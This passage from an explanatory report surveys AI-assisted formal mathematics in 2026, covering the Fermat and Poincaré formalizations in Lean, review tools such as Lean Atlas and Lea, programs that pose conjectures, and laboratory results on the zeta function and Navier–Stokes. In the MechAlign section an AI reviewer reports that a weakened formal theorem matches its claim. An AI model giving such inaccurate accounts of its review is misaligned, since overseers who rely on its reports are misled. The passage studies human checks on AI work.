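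Buzzard's own project isn't finished. It has £1 million in funding from a British research council until September 2029, and by then it aims to show that the theorem follows from results known in the 1980s, according to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*. Anthropic's run went further, because its agents proved everything their argument needed. But Buzzard had also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof.

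Anthropic's code does neither of these things, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write such a document. The agents also formalized a different proof from the one in Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, which describes a modern route that Richard Taylor planned almost entirely, in discussions with Buzzard. The two projects target the same statement, but people made very different decisions in each.

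| Decision | Imperial College project, from 2024 | Anthropic's run, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Buzzard | Peng |
| Writing its formal statement | People | People, in one line |
| Choosing intermediate statements | Taylor and Buzzard planned the route; people write the blueprint | Claude agents, following a published proof |
| Ordering the work | Buzzard and contributors | Claude agents, with occasional human instructions |
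| Proving | Mostly people | Claude agents, who also adapted human-written files |
| Accepting the result | Lean and human reviewers | Lean, comparator and nanoda; Buzzard repeated the comparator check |

### What reading one line secured

People could read one line and trust that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from Lean's axioms, however the agents had defined modular curves and the other objects in the proof. This is a very good result for oversight through statements, since no person had read most of the proof, but the theorem was also about as favorable a case as a deep theorem can be.

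That confidence doesn't extend to the other theorems in the proof, which include restricted versions of results named after Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell. The project's documentation warns that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem." A mathematician who wanted to use Ribet's theorem elsewhere would have to read the agents' version and the definitions underneath it, and might find that it didn't apply.

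The statement also didn't require code that other people could use. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project's work. Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Prove2Me was supposed to encourage reuse, but agents had put most of their lemmas inside individual proofs instead of on cards that others could import.

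Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon", since each layer of this one rests on the layers below. That seems true within the finished proof, but the proof also needs maintenance. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs.

The team also removed the agents' comments, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, from the published code. Some of those comments might have explained why an agent preferred one lemma to another, or what happened on day 7. Outsiders can still verify every step of the proof, but they have only the excerpts Anthropic selected to explain the choices behind it.

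The team could have required more by adding, for example, the general form of Ribet's theorem to the target file. Comparator would then have rejected the restricted version. But people would have had to read much more than one line, including definitions of modular forms, their levels and the representations attached to them.

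## The Poincaré conjecture: people reviewed ninety statements

In the Fermat run, people wrote the target statement and Claude agents chose everything else. A month later, a team based mainly at Peking University finished a formalization of the Poincaré conjecture in which people made more of the choices. Mathematicians planned a route through the known proof and reviewed about 90 formal statements along it, while AI agents wrote the proofs. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) give these statements much of the credit for speeding up a slow project.

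### The theorem

If you lay a loop of string on a ball, you can always shrink it to a point without lifting it off. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. The Poincaré conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces of finite size with no edge. If every loop in such a space shrinks to a point, the space has the same shape as the three-sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in four-dimensional space. Grigori Perelman proved this in three preprints in 2002 and 2003.

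The team's target statement, without its first line, reads:

```
∀ (M : Type u) [TopologicalSpace M] [T2Space M] [SecondCountableTopology M]
  [ChartedSpace (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)) M]
  [CompactSpace M] [SimplyConnectedSpace M],
  Nonempty (M ≃ₜ ThreeSphere)
```

The square brackets contain the conditions on M. `ChartedSpace` means that M looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near each point, `CompactSpace` means that it has finite size, and `SimplyConnectedSpace` means that every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. `T2Space` and `SecondCountableTopology` exclude some pathological spaces. The last line is the claim that a continuous matching with a continuous inverse exists between M and the three-sphere. Without `CompactSpace` the statement would be false, because ordinary infinite space meets all the other conditions.

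Every term comes from Mathlib except `ThreeSphere`, which the file defines in one line. A person therefore has almost as little project code to read as for Fermat's Last Theorem, but needs to know more mathematics and trust more of Mathlib.

A second group independently formalized the same theorem that month. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton-Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Qin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) omits the condition `SecondCountableTopology`, which the other conditions imply. Mathlib already listed the conjecture as a statement to be proved, and Lean verified that the group's theorem proves Mathlib's version with no extra hypotheses. This agreement makes a mistake in the theorem statement unlikely, although all the versions rely on the same Mathlib definitions.

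Perelman's proof uses Ricci flow, which gradually changes the distances within a space according to its curvature, somewhat as heat evens out temperature. When the flow pinches part of the space into a thin neck, Perelman cuts the neck, caps the two ends, and restarts the flow. A space in which all loops shrink disappears in a finite time, and mathematicians can reconstruct its original shape from the record of cuts.

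### The slow start and the restart

The project began in May 2026 with a group of mathematicians and three AI engineers with mathematical training. They planned to formalize much of the textbook background before turning to the conjecture. Progress was slow, and they were unhappy with the quality and organization of the code. By late July they had formalized the Hopf–Rinow theorem, a basic result about shortest paths in curved spaces, but only after an AI system had failed and a mathematician had reorganized the proof more clearly. In August they completed a blueprint in ordinary language, following a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian. The early work also produced about 500,000 lines of Lean.

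In September the team restarted the formalization from scratch around about 90 milestones, each consisting of a Lean statement and the definitions it needed. The main phase took slightly more than two weeks and produced about 3.2 million lines of Lean. The team cut this to 2.8 million lines, an average of about 30,000 per milestone, by keeping only what the final theorem depends on. Comparator accepted the result, with nanoda as a second kernel.

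AI subscriptions cost about $20,000, and rented servers, used mainly to compile Lean, cost another $5,000. The total excludes people's time, but it is low enough that a university group can now afford a project of this size with commercial models.

### How the team reviewed a milestone

Mathematicians and engineers chose the milestones together. They started with the named theorems in Morgan and Tian's book and adjusted the spacing according to how much Lean code they expected each step to need. Page count was a poor guide to code length. An opening footnote in the book mentions the classical result that every three-dimensional space of the relevant kind has a smooth structure, which makes calculus possible on it. That result and its supporting theory took about 650,000 lines of Lean.

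OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drafted the milestone statements in Lean. Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 checked them over several rounds, and mathematicians reviewed them on a shared dashboard. Each statement came with its mathematical source, any relevant corrections to that source, its dependencies and its intended level of generality. The corrections were needed because Morgan and Tian had published one in 2015 for a section of their book.

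The review had two passes. In the first, reviewers compared the written statement and its definitions with the source and asked whether later milestones could use it. In the second, they inspected how Lean had interpreted the code. Lean's elaborator fills in details that the author leaves out, and may do so differently than a reader expects. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of 3/2 = 1.5. If an AI formalizes this without specifying the kind of number, Lean may interpret the numbers as natural numbers, whose division rounds down, and the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. Reviewers looked for such changes in the second pass, especially unintended parameters and assumptions. The team also required that the meaning of a statement not depend on any proof still marked `sorry`.

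Once the team had frozen a statement, agents could report problems with it but not change it. The relevant mathematicians considered each problem and, if they agreed, a coordinator recorded the correction and reopened the reviews it affected. Meanwhile, work on other milestones continued. These rules were stricter than those of the Brascamp–Lieb project, where the agent could add a missing hypothesis by itself.

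Zhang and colleagues say that mathematicians reviewed the statements before or alongside the proving, so agents may sometimes have worked on statements that later changed. People could not read every line of the finished proofs, so a bot compiled them and merged the ones that passed.

The team does not report how long the reviews took or how many statements reviewers corrected, so another group can't easily estimate how much work a similar review would be. The team thanks four people for reviewing the final theorem and the "key intermediate milestones", so all 90 statements may not have received equal attention.

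### Three interventions by mathematicians

Milestone 22 belongs to the part of the proof showing that Ricci flow can't squeeze a region into too small a volume for its curvature. Mathematicians had to decide how general its statements should be. They restricted the main estimate to dimension three, because the rest of the proof needed nothing more. But they kept a supporting result, about how fast the volume of a large ball grows with its radius, in every dimension, because its proof works by induction on dimension and the three-dimensional case relies on a lower one. Making these choices required knowing how the team would prove each result as well as where it would use it.

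Milestone 28, a curvature estimate for studying the places where the flow breaks down, was missing part of its argument. The proof takes a limit of a sequence of local pieces of spaces, but the agents only had a theorem for complete spaces, which have no missing points or edges that a path could run into after a finite distance. A mathematician identified the missing local version of the theorem, explained the geometric contradiction that would finish the proof, and supplied references. This gave the agents specific tasks to work on.

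Milestones 64 and 65 compare families of loops as they change shape. The comparison starts with an annulus, a ring-shaped surface whose two edges are the loops. The statement had relied on such a surface existing whenever both loops wind the same number of times around an auxiliary circle, but equal winding doesn't guarantee one. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, two loops can each go once around the hole while only one of them also goes once through it. Neither can slide into the other's position, so no annulus on the surface connects them. Reviewers made the initial annulus an explicit assumption, which later steps then had to supply.

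They also made the conclusion stronger. The revised milestone returns a particular family of polygonal approximations to the loops, together with bounds on their errors and areas and estimates for the curves that evolve from them. It would have been easier to prove only that a suitable approximation exists, but then the proof of the next milestone might have had one approximation with a small error and another with a small area, and no guarantee that any single approximation had both.

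None of these changes was needed to trust the final theorem, since a false milestone can't support a complete proof. The mathematicians mainly prevented wasted work, which they could do because they understood what each statement was for.

### Why the second attempt was faster

Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed-up mainly to using a small set of reviewed statements as fixed interfaces. Earlier tasks had been broad, such as formalizing a whole chapter, so agents could prove many results without anyone knowing how much remained. Mathematicians had also reviewed the code only after agents wrote it, too late to influence the work. With these statements as milestones, the team could see which were finished and could tell more easily whether a stuck agent needed a missing lemma, a better reference or a different statement. Three engineers using different tools could also work in parallel,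 because each knew exactly what the others would deliver.

This explanation is plausible, but the team did not run a controlled comparison. By September it had a blueprint and four months of experience, which it acknowledges were valuable. It may also have had much better models. GPT-6 Astra did most of the proving, and Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of it on the Erdős problems that same month, so the team can't have had the released model in May. The team might have gone much faster in September even with its old workflow.

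The Fermat run is a reason to doubt that human review was essential for speed. Its agents wrote and checked their own intermediate statements and finished a larger proof in eleven days, although they had more existing work to build on. Qin and colleagues also proved the Poincaré conjecture, and their short paper describes no comparable review of milestones. Both the Fermat and Peking University projects gave agents fixed statements to prove separately. So there is better evidence for fixing the statements than for having people review them, at least if the only goal is to finish.

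The Peking University team also wants a library that other people can use, and human review seems more important for that goal. A geometer might learn from a reviewed milestone what a result says. But the team cautions that listing an intermediate theorem in its paper doesn't mean anyone has validated the corresponding mathematics, or that the code is ready for reuse. People controlled the statements at about 90 points, but between them the agents often made their own choices, and their proofs didn't always follow Morgan and Tian's route.

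### Working out what to read

A theorem is harder to review when its statement uses definitions from its own project. In October 2026, members of the second Poincaré group and others formalized Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which implies Poincaré's. Under Thurston's conjecture, every closed, oriented three-dimensional space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. In *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to write the code and GPT-6 Astra to review it. The human authors were responsible for what the statements mean.

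The project's target statement takes more than 20 lines and uses terms that the project defines itself, such as `IsPrime`, `TorusDecomposition` and `HasThurstonAtlas`. Some of these definitions involve choices of convention. For example, the project counts the three-sphere as a prime space so that the sphere has a decomposition too. To know exactly what the theorem claims, a reader has to find and read all such definitions in a very large codebase.

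Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Atlas to help with that search. It displays a project's dependency graph, and an algorithm called Lean Compass selects the items that can affect the meaning of a theorem:

1. Start with the theorems someone wants to rely on.
2. From each theorem, follow the names that appear in its statement, but ignore those that appear only in its proof.
3. From each definition, follow the names in its type and also those in its body.
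4. Continue until there is nothing new to add, stopping at Mathlib and Lean's own library. Then add every axiom the project declares.

For the earlier theorem that 6 divides `gap n`, where `gap n` means n³ − n, Lean Compass keeps `gap` because the statement mentions it. If the proof uses a lemma that 2 divides `gap n`, the algorithm drops the lemma, because the kernel checks the proof. But the algorithm has to look inside the definition of `gap`, because the type of `gap` specifies only that it takes an integer and returns an integer, which would still be true if someone changed it to always return zero.

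The authors tested the algorithm on six projects. For each theorem, they compared the number of project items it depends on in any way with the number left after running the algorithm.

| Project | Theorems tested | Average reduction | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem and related results | 8 | 99% | 309 items to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 9 | 96.2% | 1,963 to 5 |
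| Brownian motion | 5 | 94.4% | 227 to 14 |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 5 | 69.0% | 196 to 94 |
| Imperial College's Fermat project | 6 | 59.8% | 23 to 16 |
| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 5 | 27.3% | 9 to 8 |

In the Brownian motion example, the main theorem depends on 227 items, and a person needs to read 14 of them to understand its statement. Readers could skip a large share of the items where most of the dependencies came from proofs, but few in the signature project, where most were definitions that affect the statements.

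The authors counted items but didn't measure how long people took to review them. One definition of a modular form may take longer to check than a hundred simple definitions. The procedure also relies on Mathlib being correct, and it doesn't establish what the lemmas it drops mean.

Another limitation is that Lean Compass drops unproved statements that a theorem uses only in its proof, because a `sorry` is not an axiom that the project declares. One of the tested theorems comes from Erdős problem 392, which Kontorovich worked on for Tao's number theory network, and Lean Compass reduces its 315 items to the theorem itself. The dangerous mistakes in that network were in imported statements that contributors had left unproved. A reader therefore also needs to run Lean's axiom check to make sure no `sorry` remains.

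A newer tool, LeanTrace, selects declarations in a similar way after Lean has elaborated them. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used it to examine 201 main theorems from 173 of OpenAI's mathematical projects. One of the accompanying papers claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. The formal theorem is therefore weaker, since a shape of higher dimension would also satisfy it.

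The omission is not visible in the theorem's first line, `theorem main : MainStatement`. LeanTrace selected 24 of the 4,550 declarations in the files behind the theorem, and those 24 were enough to show that a condition was missing. OpenAI had disclosed the omission in its notes. But when the researchers gave Astra access to the whole project, it reported that the formal theorem matched the claim. Shen and colleagues say it concentrated on details of the proof.

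This was a single exploratory test, and the researchers have not yet compared the review methods systematically. But it is a reason for caution about projects that rely on an AI reviewer, such as the geometrization proof or *LeanMarathon*.

Once a person knows which statements to read, they still have to compare them with the mathematics. *EconCSLib* has a dashboard that shows the paper's statement next to the Lean version and an AI's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The translating AI doesn't see the paper, so it can't copy what the author meant. The dashboard records each verdict with the reviewer's identity and a fingerprint of the Lean statement. The library's developers call this comparison the main bottleneck and the most common source of errors. For example, a formal statement may assume something that the paper proves.

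### Intervening during a run

Lean Atlas helps people inspect an existing project. Lea, an open-source system from New York University and its collaborators, is meant to let mathematicians change the work while agents are doing it. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, argue that most current systems involve the mathematician only before and after an autonomous run. They cite the small survey by Collins and colleagues, in which most respondents wanted to keep high-level control.

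Lea has two interfaces. In LeaChat, the mathematician watches the agent work and can edit the proof, refuse an action, rewrite part of the blueprint or suggest a different strategy. The system records whether a person or an agent made each change to the proof. LeaOverleaf works inside Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical papers. An author marks the definitions and theorems to formalize, and the system writes their status back into the paper.

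A result is "formalized" when Lean accepts it without `sorry`, and "verified" when a stricter check also confirms its type, its axioms and the kernel's verdict. Only a person can mark it "audited", meaning they have reviewed it. The system ties that mark to the source text, the Lean code and every project file the code imports, and removes it if any of them changes. This should prevent an agent from altering a definition after someone approves it. But people may have to repeat a review when only a proof has changed, which a rule like Lean Compass's could avoid. A person can also mark a result "audited" without reading it carefully.

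A worked example shows how Lea handles a false statement. An author writes that for natural numbers d and n, if d divides n, then d ≤ n. The agent disproves this, because every number divides 0, and reports the counterexample. The author then adds the condition n ≥ 1. The system marks the old attempt as out of date and proves the corrected theorem. The audit mark on the definition of "divides" remains, since nothing it depends on has changed.

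The main evaluation is one case study about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. If you draw a partition as rows of dots, with the longest row at the top, the largest square that fits in the top left corner is its Durfee square. Sorting partitions by the side s of this square gives the identity

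∑ p(n)Xⁿ = ∑ X^(s²) / ((1 − X)(1 − X²)···(1 − Xˢ))²

where p(n) is the number of partitions of n, and both sums start at 0. For n = 4, the terms with s = 1 and s = 2 contribute 4 and 1, which matches the five partitions above. Only 2 + 2 has a Durfee square of side 2.

A mathematician outlined the proof in a few chat messages, and Lea, using GPT-5.5, completed it in three sessions. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of which confirmed a definition or approach that Lea had proposed. Lea got confirmation for every new core definition. The mathematician made a substantive correction in only one message. Near the end, Lea proposed a theorem that the partition series has the Durfee counts as its coefficients. The theorem was true, but it nearly restated an earlier lemma and lacked the product formula the mathematician had asked for. Lean would have accepted it, but the mathematician noticed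 the problem because Lea showed them the statement and asked whether it was what they wanted.

The six decisions fell as follows:

| Decision | Poincaré conjecture, September 2026 | Durfee squares with Lea |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The team | The mathematician |
| Writing its formal statement | Mathematicians reviewed the target; GPT-6 Astra drafted the milestones | Lea, with the mathematician's correction |
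| Choosing intermediate statements | Mathematicians and engineers chose about 90; agents chose the rest | The mathematician outlined them; Lea filled in the details |
| Ordering the work | Engineers between milestones; agents within them | The mathematician gave the outline; Lea ordered the steps within it |
| Proving | AI agents, with mathematicians' help when they got stuck | Lea |
| Accepting the result | Lean, comparator and nanoda, after people reviewed the target | Lean and the mathematician |

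Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared Lea with other systems or tested it across different areas of mathematics. Their case was also small, with four main Lean files and a mathematician who already knew the subject. One person could approve every core definition in a short conversation. Nobody could have done that at the speed of the Fermat run, so a project of that size would have to ask people about a small selection of its statements, much as the Peking University team did with its 90 milestones.

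## Systems and laboratories that choose the questions

The mathematician who used Lea could reject a true theorem because they knew which theorem they wanted. A program that invents its own problems needs a substitute for that knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sketches such a program, which runs in an endless loop. It picks a goal, works on it for a limited time, learns from the attempt, and decides which results to keep. The program may generate the goal itself or receive it from outside.

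Posing a question and deciding how much work it gets are separate steps in that loop, but saying that an AI "chose" a problem can blur them. A machine can propose a question and leave people to decide how much effort to give it. It can also decide how to allocate effort on a question that a person posed a century ago. At an AI laboratory, the company may make both decisions by picking a famous problem and paying for the computing.

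### A program that sets its own exercises

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, describe Minimo, which starts with the axioms of a small area of mathematics and a language model that has never seen any human mathematics. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At each point the software allows only symbols that could continue a grammatical statement, so even the untrained model produces well-formed claims, though many are false.
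2. The same model guides a search for a proof of each conjecture, and every search has the same limit.
3. The program rates each proved conjecture by how unlikely the model was to find its proof. It labels the most unlikely tenth "hard" and the most likely half "trivial".
4. The model trains on the proofs and the labeled conjectures, then tries to write hard ones in the next round.

Early on, the program proved only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, so it also learned from failed searches. For example, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it might prove that 2 + 1 = 3, which it would then treat as a conjecture it could have made. Without learning from failed searches, it reverted to easy conjectures.

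In arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory, the conjectures became harder over five rounds and the program got better at proving them. The longest proofs in group theory grew from four steps to nine. The program also got better at proving theorems people had written for students, which it had never trained on. By the end it could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, the lemma that *LeanArchitect*'s addition example leaves unproved, marked `sorry`.

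Its conjectures were much less impressive. In group theory, the one with the longest proof was a statement no mathematician would ask about: for any g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing. If you replace (g⁻¹)² with e, both sides are products of e with itself, so both equal e.

The reward helps explain the result, since a statement can count as hard just because it takes many routine steps to prove. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if the model gives each correct step a probability of one half, a three-step proof has a probability of 1 in 8 and a nine-step proof 1 in 512. Poesia and colleagues add that the program can't build up lemmas or definitions, so it mostly finds harder conjectures by making them longer.

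Minimo proposes questions but has little say over effort, because the researchers gave every conjecture the same search budget.

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's STP (2025) uses a similar loop with language models that have already trained on human text. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), STP trains one model to write theorems that the current prover can barely prove. The prover also practices on an existing set of theorems, as *Bourbaki* (2025) explains. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics even when the starting examples are varied, and that training can become unstable. A narrow set of exercises can still improve a prover, but whether a theorem is barely provable depends on the prover's current ability and has no direct connection to what a mathematician would want to know.

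### Rewarding a program for rediscovery

Another approach is to reward a program for finding mathematics that people already value. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions as well as conjectures. One of its nine rules for making definitions turns "x × z = y" into "there is some z for which x × z = y", which defines what it means for x to divide y. Four more rules turn definitions into conjectures, which an automated prover called Z3 tries to settle.

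The rules can generate far more concepts than anyone could explore, so the program needs a score to decide which ones to develop. Earlier systems used scores that people wrote, such as one that favored concepts that take few steps to build. Tsoukalas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write scoring programs and repeatedly revise the most successful ones.

To measure success, they listed 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book and counted how many the program rediscovered in a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found about 4 of the 180 with random choices, about 9 with the best handwritten score, and 22 and 24 with the two versions of the evolved score. It reached powers and prime numbers but rarely found the book's conjectures. Even the best of the scoring programs gave some odd scores. For example, they rated the concept of equality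 too highly, which led to many redundant statements.

Unlike anything in Minimo, the evolved score determines where effort goes. But people chose the standard used to select the score, and a valuable concept missing from the book would earn no credit under that standard. The method can teach a program to rediscover known mathematics, but we don't know whether the same score would be useful beyond it.

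### What mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared several measures of interest with choices mathematicians had made, using Mathlib as the main source of data. These choices included which theorems to list as a file's main results, which to put on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and which to give names, like Fermat's little theorem.

The study tested how well one could predict these choices as soon as a theorem was proved. Each number below is the chance that a measure ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield, so guessing would score 0.5.

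| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features known at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Those features plus the model's rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

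The combination of features did better than any single feature, which is a problem for systems that rely on only one. The language model in the table, Qwen2.5-32B, is from 2024, so a current model might do better.

The three kinds of choice also reflected similar preferences. For main results, weights shared across all three scored 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to main results alone. Guessing would score 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. They kept at least 98% for the other two kinds. The shared weights favored theorems whose proofs were long relative to the statement and drew on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Minimo's group theory conjecture had almost the opposite profile, with a long statement and a short proof straight from the axioms.

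These results may overstate how well a machine could choose its own questions. People had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth writing down, while a conjecture generator has to sort through unfiltered statements. In a harder test that came closer to that situation, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 selected theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. With the trivial variants removed, the Qwen model ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. The computed features did little better than chance once Gangloff excluded those that carried hindsight from the surrounding text.

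Definitions were harder to judge too. The features available at the start scored only 0.609 for definitions that Mathlib's contributors list as main ones, while later use scored 0.677. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. If people are the ones using it, they would still have a say after the machine proposes it.

### Research agents that propose conjectures

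Several systems from 2026 work closer to current research. The agent in *Moonshine* (2026) started with the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. It studied a related class of neural networks rather than trying to settle the original problem. It formulated a "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" and looked for conditions under which the new conjecture holds. The machine arguably proposed this question, although it started from a human one.

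*MECA* (2026) describes an agent that turns a broad research direction into a precise conjecture. The agent develops the conjecture alongside possible ways to prove or refute it, and can change the assumptions when a route looks unpromising. Part of the evaluation tests whether the agent can reach a published article's conclusion without seeing the article. As with FERMAT, this rewards the agent for matching a choice people have already made.

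The agents in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) also make a first decision about whether to keep working on a conjecture. A reviewing agent searches the literature, runs computations and raises objections. It recommends stopping if any objection is "blocking", revising if a major one can be fixed, and proceeding otherwise. It also rates the conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new ideas. A 3 for interest means that the result would significantly advance understanding of the area. People wrote the scale and set the agent's budget, but the agent decides what counts as a significant advance.

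*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) criticizes much of the existing work because it optimizes for constructing mathematical objects rather than for taste in choosing problems. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) describes an informal test of such taste, the Birch Test, which he and other researchers proposed half-jokingly in 2023 and named after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must make a discovery without human steering, and the discovery must be concrete enough to state as a conjecture and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

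*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) discusses its own conjecture-mining agent, HypothesiX, in light of that test. Yang-Hui He writes that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed it so far. He considers "murmurations", a pattern that he and his colleagues found in data about elliptic curves, a near miss because number theorists are still working on it but people had steered the search. Another near miss was a conjecture about knots, which he doesn't think was hard enough because the researchers proved it themselves.

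This is one informed opinion, since he helped invent the test and the test depends on taste, but it fits the rest of the evidence. In 2026 AI systems settled many questions that mathematicians had cared about for decades, while the questions AI systems proposed attracted much less attention.

### Anthropic's result on the zeta function

The laboratories' best-known results mostly answer old questions. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Infinitely many of these zeros affect the distribution of the primes, and the hypothesis is that all of those lie on one vertical line. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

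According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, set the goal by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found the new bound while trying.

Accounts differ on whether Claude changed the question deliberately. Anthropic calls the bound an unintended by-product, while Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes Claude as quickly giving up on the hypothesis and turning to a similar one. Either way, the question wasn't new, since mathematicians had been raising the bound for decades. Claude combined recent work by four of them with a paper from 2000.

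The new question was also less closely related to the old one than it sounds. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not settle the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of an infinite set. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but they make up 0% of the whole numbers. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that he saw no route from these methods to the hypothesis, but he thought the result contained a real new idea.

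Sumner's most important decision was probably to continue. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. His other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial skepticism. If so, Claude might have given up too early had it been left to decide. But Claude decided how to divide the work. Two subagents developed the main ideas, 30 others tried to find new ones and failed, and 13 checked the arguments.

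Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper on short notice. Claude and another staff member formalized the result in Lean, and the formalization passed comparator.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw this as evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it." He seems right about the choice of direction, since nobody asked for this bound. The bound is also an exception to Yang-Hui He's observation that serious mathematicians prompted nearly all of the year's notable results.

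### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim and its 722 manuscripts

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The problem was already on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said it pursued the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The company reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

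The company decided to work on this problem, by its own account, at least partly in response to competition. The problem was just as important a year earlier, when nobody was spending that much money on it.

The rivals included Alpöge, who had been working on fluid equations in a personal capacity with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two released their papers on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The papers show that some of the equations describing fluids pushed by a smooth outside force can fail after a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI's result also concerned a forced version. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge had. Some people have accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly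 denies.

ETV Bharat reports that many people find OpenAI's result credible, but the Clay Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize. The result also has a Lean formalization, but according to a preprint, it does not match the paper's argument.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI's repository listed 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%, as formalized in Lean. Yang-Hui He says mathematicians generally think the quality ranges from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

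He also says that the manuscripts address 372 open problems. If so, other people had posed the questions, and some came from the Erdős list. That still leaves much room to choose, because mathematics has far more than 372 open problems. Before the October release, he had noticed that most of the problems people gave to AI were in combinatorics and number theory. He attributed this to who was supplying the problems and to the availability of curated lists, and saw no clear pattern in which types of problem AI could solve.

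A collection of successful proofs is also little evidence of how a model would do on problems that nobody had selected. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. OpenAI's models produced candidate solutions to about 60% of them over three passes, with somewhat more counterexamples than proofs. Some answers missed the intended meaning of the conjecture, for example by offering the trivial group, which has only one element, as a counterexample. The 60% is therefore not a rate of correct solutions, but a company with such a model would have a very wide choice of problems to announce.

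OpenAI's choice of questions affects people outside the company. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" before young researchers had time to adapt. Those researchers had also chosen their questions but had no say in when OpenAI would answer them.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

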